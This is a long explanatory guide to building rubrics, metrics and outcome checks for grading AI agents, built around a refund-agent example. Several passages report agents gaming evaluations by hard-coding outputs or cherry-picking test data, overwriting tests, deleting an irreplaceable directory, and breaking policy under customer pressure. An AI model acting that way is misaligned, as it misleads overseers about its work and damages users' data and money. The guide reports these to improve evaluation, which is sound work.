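# Designing Rubrics and Metrics for Evaluating AI Agents

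## What rubrics and metrics are, and how an agent is graded

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as searching a database, writing to it and then sending a message about what it did. Evaluating an agent means giving it work and scoring how the work went, which requires first deciding what good work is. A rubric is a written scoring guide that sets out what to judge and what each level of performance looks like. A metric is a rule that turns verdicts or measurements into a number, such as the share of tasks an agent completes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes how organisations use evaluation results directly in decisions to release an agent, give it more autonomy or withdraw it.

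An annoyed customer asks an online shop's AI support agent to refund a $140 lamp that arrived broken. The shop's policy caps refunds at $100 and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before paying. The agent should therefore verify the customer's identity, look up the policy, refund $100 and explain why it can't refund the full $140. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a version of this case. Most people would agree on what the agent should do, but it is much less obvious how to score an agent that refunds the right amount without verifying the customer's identity.

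### The parts of an evaluation

The lamp complaint is a *task*, a test case with inputs (the customer's message, the order database, the policy) and conditions for success. One attempt at it is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader* evaluates the trial using the transcript, the outcome or both.

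It is easy to confuse the outcome with the agent's closing message. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked; the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The mismatch can run the other way too. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent software requests. On the longest chains, once they had set aside tasks that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs had brought the system to the correct final state and then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer. (Nearly all of these came from two of the nine test environments, so the figure reflects those tasks more than agents in general.)

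One trial is rarely enough, because a model's output varies from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, running each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. Time limits of five to twenty minutes probably made this worse, but the paper concludes that comparing two configurations takes about five runs of each. It also found that the information given to the agent had a larger effect than the size of the model. A score therefore describes the model, the software around it and the instructions it received as one system.

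### Why an agent is harder to grade than a single answer

A grader can read the whole of a single answer but may not inspect every change an agent makes to its environment. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

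Errors also carry forward. In the usual illustration, a job needs N steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, so the whole job succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that when p is 0.99, the chance of a run with no errors drops below one half at 69 steps.

Real agents do not closely follow the formula, which assumes independent errors. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions that hard tasks may explain part of the gap in observational results like these, since they produce more errors at every point. Wan and colleagues, however, found that agents completed long chains more often than independent errors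 would predict. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks gave 41% for a chain of twenty, but the observed rate was 74%. Some of that difference arose because their grader did not recheck every intermediate step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law, which seems right.

The dependence between errors matters more to a rubric writer than the exact curve. Ten wrong steps in a transcript may be one mistake and its nine consequences. Rahman and colleagues classed only 39% of the mistakes in the last third of a run as new. In such a run, a rubric that deducts a point for every wrong step would penalize the same mistake repeatedly.

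An agent can also reach a good result by different routes. The support agent can look up the order before or after it verifies the customer, and can ask one question or three. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks with it while working on a shop or airline database under a written policy. At the end, code compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. The rest of the conversation can vary. Yao, Shinn and colleagues had to word each customer's instructions so tightly that only one final database was possible, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times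 to find ambiguities they had missed.

Yao and colleagues concede that a pass does not guarantee a good trial. The agent might process a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would look the same. For this reason, *CXBench* (2026), a later benchmark for regulated customer service, scores the process separately. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that refusal is the correct response in many tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In those tasks, a database check alone cannot distinguish an agent that applied the policy from one that did nothing.

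A trial can also fail when the agent finds a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the one the task called for. An airline might disagree, and writing the grading code more carefully would not settle which of them is right.

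### Four decisions behind a score

Complaints that an evaluation "doesn't work" often run several decisions together. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, who interviewed 19 practitioners working on products that use language models, separate four:

- The *construct* is the quality of interest, such as accuracy or usefulness in an emergency.
- The *measurement* is the way of observing it, for instance a scoring program, user ratings or an expert's assessment.
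- The *metric* is the number computed.
- The *criterion*, in their usage, is the threshold that counts as good.

In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is one way to measure it, and an F1 above 0.95 is the criterion. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system raises false alarms or misses real cases. Writers on rubrics mostly use "criterion" to mean a single requirement that a grader judges on its own, so "threshold" is the safer word for a pass mark.

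For the refund agent, the construct might be compliance with the refund policy. Code could observe it by reading the amount in each refund call, or a person could observe it by reading the transcript. The metric might be the share of trials that comply. It might instead be pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of a task, which Yao and colleagues proposed for work where customers need the right treatment every time. The shop then picks a threshold, such as 99%.

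The quality being evaluated, the measurement, the metric, and the threshold can each be wrong while the others are fine. Suppose an agent may refund a customer at most $100 in total, but the code only checks that no single refund call exceeds $100. An agent that sends two payments of $70 passes, even though it has refunded $140. Compliance is worth evaluating and the pass rate is calculated correctly, but the measurement misses the violation. Raising the threshold to 99.9% wouldn't fix that.

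A team can also measure a quality but leave it out of the score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an airline-reservations task whose stated aim is a policy-compliant agent. A language model grades each conversation for compliance, but that grade has zero weight in the final score, which is based on the database and the required facts. The grade is excluded to keep the score directly comparable with published τ²-bench results. As a result, the score does not reflect policy breaches that leave the database and the required facts intact.

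### Rubrics and their origin in education

Rubrics come from the marking of student essays, which has no answer key. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, and let them grade by their own standards. There were nine possible grades. 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell exactly together.

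More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of judgements that move together, found five "schools of thought" among the readers. According to Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, they focused on ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. By 1974 Diederich had turned these into a rating slip that scored eight criteria on a five-point scale and gave ideas and organization double weight. Two years of testing produced descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion. Suskie credits him with pioneering what educators now call the analytic rubric.

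*What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), by the education scholar James Popham, divides a rubric into three parts: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. The main division in strategy is between itemised and holistic scoring. With an itemised rubric ("analytic" in education), the grader scores each criterion separately, and a metric may combine the scores afterwards. In holistic grading, the grader weighs everything together and gives one overall judgement, either a rating or a choice between two pieces of work. Holistic graders can also have written guidance, often anchors, which are descriptions or examples that show what one level of the scale means.

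An itemised rubric for the refund agent could mix several kinds of criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, distinguishes binary criteria, which are met or unmet, from ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels, and nominal criteria, which have unordered categories. Whether the agent verified the customer's identity is binary, how clearly it explained the cap is ordinal, and which reason it gave for the missing $40 is nominal.

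*APEX-Agents* (2026) applies itemised grading to 480 tasks, with eight trials of each task per agent. A language model judges each criterion independently, using the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the transcript. A criterion such as "verified identity before paying" would be hard to grade this way, because looking up a customer changes nothing and so wouldn't appear in the log.

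Much of the older advice on rubrics also applies to grading agents. DePaul University's *Evaluating Rubrics*, a guide for its teachers, asks whether a rubric covers the important criteria and nothing unrelated, whether its author has tested it on student work, and whether different scorers can apply it consistently.

### Code, people and models as graders

The obvious way to grade the payment is with an outcome check, which is code that inspects the outcome and returns pass or fail. Here it can look up the refund in the database and compare it with $100. Such checks are fast, inexpensive to run, and return the same result every time, but they are brittle. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, until an Anthropic researcher found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Other tasks had ambiguous instructions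 or results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. Because the grading and the software changed at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the grading.

People can judge things that code cannot, such as whether an explanation would have satisfied an annoyed customer, and Anthropic treats expert judgement as the gold standard. But people are slow and expensive, and the 1961 readers show what can go wrong without a shared standard. People do better with clear definitions. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently decide whether each run contained a mistake, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of judges also matters. El Filali and Bedar warn that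 crowds choosing between two answers may favour long or assertive ones over accurate ones.

A model grader is a language model that applies a rubric, often called "LLM-as-a-judge". It can read free-form text and costs far less than an expert, so it is the usual choice for criteria such as tone. Rao and Callison-Burch list its known faults, which include sensitivity to the order of the options, different verdicts on repeated readings, and a tendency to let the judgement on one criterion affect another. Model graders are particularly weak on long transcripts. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best located it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, though every model tended either to flag good runs or to miss bad ones. A much smaller model trained on labelled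 runs beat all six at finding the mistake, so training can reduce this weakness. Anthropic advises calibrating model graders closely against human experts, letting them answer "Unknown", and using a separate grader for each dimension, meaning each aspect of performance that is judged separately.

Most teams combine code, model and human graders. In the refund case, code would check the payment, a model would grade the explanation, and a person would review a sample of both.

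### Three approaches to the standard

Once graders are chosen, they need a standard to apply, and there are three main approaches. The first is to check only the result. If the right refund is in the database and the customer has the facts, the agent succeeded, however it got there. The second is to have experts write itemised criteria for the task, so that a grader can mark the identity check, the amount and the explanation separately. The third is to have someone who knows this kind of work read everything the agent did and judge its overall quality, on the view that marking the parts separately can miss some of that quality.

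On a perfect trial all three would probably agree. They disagree when the agent pays $100 to a customer it never verified, or does everything correctly but is rude. The rubric's designers need to know whether a longer list of criteria or a finer scale would make the verdicts on those trials more accurate, whether two graders using the same rubric would reach the same verdict, and whether a high score would mean that the shop's customers and money were safe. Someone also has to decide whether partly correct work earns any credit, and whether the engineers, the shop or the people the agent serves should make that decision. If the shop raises its cap to $150 next year, it will have to change the rubric in a way that still lets it compare new scores with old ones.

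## The case for judging an agent by the result it leaves behind

The customer with the broken lamp wants a refund. If $100 has reached the right account, nothing else in the shop's records has changed, and the customer knows why the other $40 isn't coming, the agent has done most of what the shop wanted. An outcome check tests for these results. It takes little effort and is repeatable, so a team can run it after every change to the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because comparing databases removes subjectivity from the grading.

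Model graders are less consistent. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the MCP-Atlas benchmark, in which one model grades the answers to 500 tasks. When the grader received identical input twice, at the setting that should minimise randomness, its verdict changed on 72 of the tasks.

An outcome check also ignores the agent's account of itself. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* shows how much this matters. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which an agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that it should have refused to cancel. A model grader reading the conversations passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what else it had to read. A stronger model passed six. With the policy document in hand it caught all 11, but it then failed most of the conversations that were in fact correct. A trivial program caught all 11 by comparing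 whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. (The program had part of the answer key and the models did not, so the contest wasn't even. But having an answer key is the whole idea of an outcome check.)

Agents that report their own scores are a greater risk. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published scientific models and report the new results. In 5 of 12 pilot tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for instance by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data or by hard-coding the outputs. In the main study, a separate agent ran the submitted work on test data that the first agent could not access, and auditors found no gaming. Zhong and colleagues had also cleaned up the code and data by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separation alone.

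The effort in an outcome check goes into writing it. The software benchmark SWE-bench contains bugs from real projects, and when 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks to find ones with sound tests, they discarded 68.3%. Zhang and colleagues built a system that has a model write the checks instead. On Terminal-Bench, a set of technical jobs such as building an operating system from source code, the model's checks accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions. The system used GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might do better.

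### Databases, software tests and answers

To check the refund against a database, the task's author writes down the correct actions and runs them on a copy of the shop's records to produce the target state. The agent then works on a fresh copy, and code compares its final state with the target. If the comparison covers the whole database, it catches an agent that sends two payments of $70, refunds the wrong order or also changes the customer's address.

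Software tests do the same job when the result is a program. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to make its payment software enforce the $100 cap. One test submits a $140 refund request and checks that the software pays $100. It fails on the old code and should pass on the new code. Another submits a $60 request and checks that the software still pays $60, as it did before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls these "fail-to-pass" and "pass-to-pass" tests. The agent can write the fix in any way that passes both.

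Matching an answer is easier to get wrong, although it looks simpler. If the customer asks how much they can get back, code can search the agent's reply for "$100". That search also accepts "we cannot refund $100" and a reply that lists every amount from $1 to $140. Requiring the whole reply to equal "$100" would reject "one hundred dollars".

### When a pass should count

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two conditions:

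- *Task validity*: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- *Outcome validity*: the check returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

A score supports conclusions about an agent's ability only if the evaluation has both task validity and outcome validity. A coding task with excellent tests still lacks task validity if the agent can find the answer in a leftover file. Outcome validity fails when the tests miss the case that matters, even if the task itself is sensible.

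Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They then ran experiments to estimate the size of the errors.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that returns nothing passes when the right response is a refusal | 38% for doing nothing |
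| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that prints the whole database also passes tasks that search for a piece of text | 40% for printing everything |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (work on websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant content, and a model grader accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
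| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for the agent tested |

The silent agent scored 38% on the airline tasks because some of them should end with the database unchanged. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database as it was, and so does never replying. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the silent agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded even lower scores for some later models on the same tasks, with 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. Repeated trials don't expose the problem either, because the silent agent gets the same result on each task every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

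Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, although the checklist items it violates are listed under outcome validity. Either classification works, depending on what counts as success. An agent with no knowledge of ticketing rules can succeed if the task only requires leaving the database unchanged. If success means serving the customer, the check passes an agent that failed to do so.

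### What developers have repaired or retired

τ-bench has had several rounds of repair. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks. Nine had answer keys at odds with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was likely anyway, since the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, but the team checked each one by hand. *SABER* (2025), a study of safeguards for agents that change data, had already found many of the same faults. Princeton University's leaderboard now has Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version with 26 tasks. In March 2026 Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, released τ³-Bench, an update that includes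 corrections from outside audits, and it now marks the original as outdated.

Despite the repairs, an agent can still earn marks on τ-bench's successors by doing nothing. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on 146 airline and banking tasks from these benchmarks. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, and in 23 of those the agent doesn't have to tell the customer anything in particular either. An agent that does nothing would get full marks on those 23 tasks and score about 46% on the airline set, more than it did on the original.

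OpenAI has abandoned two software benchmarks. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI helped create, with three experts reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of those tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that would reject working solutions. Some models had also been trained on the benchmark's tasks and solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it later withdrew that recommendation after finding roughly 30% of the tasks faulty. By then, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding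 evaluations*.

### Good work that fails

Most of the tests that OpenAI rejected failed good work, which is the opposite of the fault that lets a silent agent pass. Anthropic gives an example from the research group METR, in which some tasks told agents to reach a stated score but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction failed and so did worse than models that ignored it.

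Bugs like that are easy to fix once someone notices them. The flight that Claude Opus 4.5 booked through a loophole in the airline's policy is harder to deal with, because the check worked as its author intended. Under Zhu and colleagues' checklist, a check should accept every state that a successful agent could reach. To comply, the author would have to either accept the unexpected booking as a right answer, and with it the loophole, or rewrite the policy to close the loophole. The code can only report a mismatch, so someone has to read the transcript to discover that this choice exists. Anthropic advises reading transcripts regularly for this reason. It also advises treating a task as probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 trials.

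It is hard to say whether checks more often reject right work or accept wrong work, because auditors tend to find the kind of error they look for. OpenAI examined tasks that a model had failed, which is where unfair rejections turn up. Zhang and colleagues built wrong solutions to see which would pass, and found mostly lenient checks. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, they confirmed by running examples that 27 of 82 checks accepted wrong work or rejected right work. One check on a data-processing task compared five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

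Both errors distort scores in a predictable way if they affect all agents equally. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of bad work that the check passes, and b the share of good work that it fails. The agent's expected score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With a and b both at 10%, an agent that completes 90% of tasks scores 82%, and one that completes 30% scores 34%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48, but their order stays the same.

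*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958, where 1 means no change). So a flawed check may be good enough for choosing between two agents but useless for deciding whether either is safe to release to customers. The ranking also becomes unreliable once one agent learns to exploit a flaw that the others haven't found.

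### Testing the check before the agent

A team can find many of these faults before any agent takes the test, by running the check on work whose quality it already knows. Zhang and colleagues do this with four kinds of case, which for the refund task might be:

- a *reference solution*, which verifies the customer, refunds $100 and explains the cap, and must pass;
- a *do-nothing agent*, which must fail;
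- a *near-miss*, such as a refund of $101, which must fail;
- an *equivalent*, such as the reference solution with an extra, harmless look at the order, which must pass.

If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible or the check may be wrong, and either way the agent isn't to blame. The near-misses matter because almost any check can reject an agent that did nothing. Of the checks for the 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 handled every case correctly. Another 33 rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and these caught only 53% of near-misses on average. Zhang and colleagues also delete one part of the check at a time to see whether the verdict changes on any of their cases. If it doesn't, the cases are not testing that part.

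Unwanted side effects need a separate check. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports 100 runs of an agent on τ²-bench airline tasks. The agent made wrong changes in 54 runs, and in 35 of those the only fault was a change the task didn't call for. A check that looked only for the expected changes could have missed all 35. The simple remedy is to compare the whole database before and after each run. This is harder on a desktop computer, where files and settings change for many harmless reasons, and Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld checked only the parts of the system relevant to each task.

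The check must also be out of the agent's reach. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace files in the archive without knowing the password.

Tasks where the agent should refuse are still hard to score, because an agent that does nothing leaves the same database as the reference solution. One remedy is to require a particular fact in the reply, such as the reason for the refusal. Another is to pair each refusal with a near-identical request that the agent should grant, and count the pair only if the agent gets both right. A do-nothing agent would then score zero on these pairs. This extends Anthropic's advice to test both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. If developers do neither, they can still do what Zhu and colleagues ask and publish the do-nothing score beside the others, so that readers know an agent can score 38% by doing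 nothing.

### What leaves no trace

None of these safeguards helps if the agent pays $100 to someone without verifying their identity, because the lookup it skipped would not have changed the database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8 to 17% of the changes agents made in τ²-bench's airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

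Sometimes the shop can make the missing step visible. If its verification tool writes a record each time it confirms a customer, an outcome check can look for that record. This works for many rules about approval and consent, but it doesn't help much with quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

A failed check also doesn't show how bad the failure was. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the project both score zero. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed it to break the policy. An airline choosing between them would have to read the transcripts to learn this.

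When a requirement leaves no evidence behind, Zhang and colleagues sensibly declare it unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. For the refund agent, the unchecked requirements would include whether the explanation made sense to an annoyed customer and, unless the tool keeps a record, whether the agent identified who it was paying.

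## The case for itemised criteria written by experts

A support manager who read the transcript of the lamp complaint could answer both questions the database leaves open, about the identity check and the explanation. An itemised rubric lets her write down what she looks for, so that other graders can check thousands more transcripts for the same things.

Itemised criteria written by experts matter most for work that no program can grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate published machine-learning research from scratch. The agent submits a whole code repository, with no single file or number to compare with an answer key. But someone who knows the research can list what a replication must contain and say how much each item matters.

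Itemised verdicts also show where an agent fails. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) graded three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The best scored 67.7%. An engineer can't do much with that number, but the individual verdicts showed that 45 to 50% of the failures involved weak synthesis of sources or requirements that the user had left unstated. The paper also labels each criterion as mandatory or optional, because a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish.

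There is some evidence of the same benefit for customer-service agents. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested two model graders on 62 τ-bench trials, 52 of which had failed. The grader with a rubric passed 6 of the failed trials, while a standard method called G-Eval passed 9. For each of the three trials that only G-Eval passed, the paper identifies the criterion that the agent had failed. The sample is small, and both graders also failed 8 of the 10 successful trials.

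Written criteria are also easier to dispute. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers to health questions against physicians' criteria. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, argues that the physicians gave no clear rationale for ranking one point above another and didn't link their criteria to the medical evidence. Whether or not that is fair, a doctor can assess the objection one criterion at a time. This would be much harder if a physician had only given each answer a score, such as 6 out of 10.

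### From a requirement to a criterion

A rubric writer starts with what the task requires. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, tells writers to trace every criterion to something the agent's instructions require, demonstrate or encourage. The shop's policy requires an identity check before payment, so the rubric should cover it. Other requirements are unwritten. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Likewise, a support agent shouldn't make an annoyed customer give the order number twice, even without an instruction to avoid it.

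The writer then assigns each requirement to a dimension. The identity check belongs under compliance with policy, and the repeated question under efficiency. This sorting makes gaps easier to notice, such as ten requirements about the payment and none about the message. It also lets the team report a separate score for each dimension. HealthBench has five dimensions: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following.

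A dimension is still too broad to grade. "Complies with policy" leaves the grader to decide which policy matters and what would count as breaking it. "A successful identity check appears in the transcript before the first refund call" leaves much less to decide. Guides to writing criteria largely agree on what makes the second version better:

- It covers one requirement. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, would split a criterion that asks for both the name of the god of war and his parents.
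- It contains the answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accepts the version that adds Ottawa.
- It describes behaviour that a grader can see. *DRACO* replaces an instruction to be thorough with "the agent checks all pages until receiving an empty result".
- It doesn't overlap with another criterion, so the agent doesn't lose marks twice for one error.

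*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, also has experts specify the units, dates and tolerances for numbers, so that graders don't have to search the web. A tolerance would have prevented the problem with 96.12 and 96.124991….

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, considers a criterion objective if most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Anthropic applies a similar test to whole tasks, asking whether two experts working independently would reach the same pass or fail verdict.

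Graders may lack knowledge that doesn't fit in a criterion, such as which figures an accountant would expect to be negative. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends writing such conventions down once, in guidance that is separate from the criteria and applies to every task in the domain. The shop's guidance could define a successful identity check, perhaps as a match on both email address and order number. If the shop later changes the definition, it can edit that one document instead of hundreds of criteria.

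The last step is to write anchors. A criterion with two verdicts may need only one example of each, but a scale needs a description of every level. *FinProBench* (2026), which grades the work of financial agents, gives 0 to 4 points according to how many of four named risk measures a report lists. It excludes descriptions such as "the analysis is deep and thorough", which give a grader nothing to check.

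Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to their criteria raised agreement between model and human graders by 1 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. When they had a language model rewrite the criteria with more qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Adding text to criteria evidently doesn't always make them clearer, although the experiment doesn't show which of the model's additions lowered agreement.

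In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) used part of HealthBench to test whether specific criteria help several model graders prefer a physician's answer to a bad one. The graders chose correctly most often when they had criteria written for that particular question. With broader criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties. The test probably overstates the benefit of specific criteria, because Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow rubrics for unrelated questions. A grader with a criterion about the actual question would easily spot an answer to a different one.

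### Trying the criteria on real attempts

*RubricBench* has its annotators write criteria before they see any answers, so that they don't tailor the standard to one answer. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, having a model compare failed runs with successful ones and propose criteria that a grader would judge differently for the two groups. A team can do both by drafting the criteria blind and then trying them on several attempts.

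*RubricCraft* (2026) gives an example of why the second step is worth the effort. A user asks an agent to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums, and no changes to other sheets. In one attempt, the agent pastes in the sums as fixed numbers, which will go out of date when the sales figures change. In another, it restyles a header on a different sheet. The writer had no reason to ask whether fixed numbers are acceptable, or whether a new style counts as a change, until the attempts differed.

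A rubric should also accept work that its writer knows to be good. For *APEX-Agents*, experts wrote an ideal output for every task and graded it by hand against their own criteria.

Some criteria are worth keeping even if they don't separate good runs from bad. If all the agents under test verify the customer, for example, that criterion doesn't help compare them, but the shop still wants to know if next month's version stops verifying customers.

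### A rubric for the refund agent

Applied to the lamp complaint, the method might produce the following.

| Dimension | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The trial ends with a refund in the database and a message telling the customer about it. | The trial ends without a refund, or the agent pays and never tells the customer. |
| Correctness | The customer receives the full $100 allowed, on the lamp order. | The customer receives less than $100, or the agent refunds a different order. |
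| Compliance with policy | A successful identity check comes before the first refund call, and all refunds together total no more than $100. | The agent pays before the check or after a failed one, or its refunds total more than $100. |
| Conduct of the steps | The agent reads the policy and the order record before it tells the customer an amount. | The agent promises $140 and then looks up the cap. |
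| Communication | The agent tells the customer that the refund is $100 and that the cap is the reason for the missing $40. | The agent says only that it has processed a refund, or gives a reason that isn't in the policy. |
| Efficiency | The agent asks for each piece of information once and finishes within ten turns. | The agent asks again for something the customer has already provided, or takes more than ten turns. |

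Most rows contain more than one requirement, so each of those would become several criteria. The compliance row, for example, needs one criterion for the identity check and another for the cap. Code can grade the refund amount and count the turns, but a person or a model has to read the messages.

A $140 refund is both the wrong amount and a breach of policy, so correctness and compliance could easily overlap. In this version, correctness covers only whether the customer received everything due, and compliance covers whether the shop paid too much. The two payments of $70 therefore count once, under compliance.

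The agent that does nothing is a problem here too. It never asks a question twice and finishes within ten turns, so it would get full marks for efficiency. *When the Critic Falls Behind* allows "not applicable" as a verdict alongside "satisfied" and "violated". The shop could use that verdict for efficiency whenever the agent hasn't completed the task.

The ten-turn limit comes from Anthropic's version of the refund case. It is the hardest number in the table to defend, since an agent that takes twelve turns because the customer keeps changing the subject has done nothing wrong.

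### Rewriting a vague criterion

Anthropic's example also includes the criterion "Resolution was clearly explained". It is short and sensible, and two careful graders could easily disagree about it. One might pass any polite message that mentions the refund, while the other expects a reason for the missing $40. A more usable version has two criteria:

1. In a message to the customer, the agent says that the refund is $100.
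2. In a message to the customer, the agent says that it can't refund the other $40 because the shop caps refunds at $100. Met: "Our limit is $100, so I can't return the last $40." Not met: "That's the most I can do today."

The revised criteria replace "clearly" with the amount and the reason, because "clearly" leaves graders to rely on their own opinion and doesn't specify what the customer needs to know. The amount and the reason have separate criteria, so an agent that gives only the amount passes one and fails the other, and the team can see which part went wrong.

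The phrase "in a message to the customer" specifies where the grader should look. Without it, a grader might give credit for a reason that appears only in the agent's private notes. The figures save the grader from having to work out the cap from the policy document. The agent can still choose how to word the message.

The examples cover borderline cases. "That's the most I can do today" is polite and may sound like an explanation, but it doesn't tell the customer why. An obviously bad example, such as a message about a different order, would have been less useful because nobody needs help to recognise that it fails.

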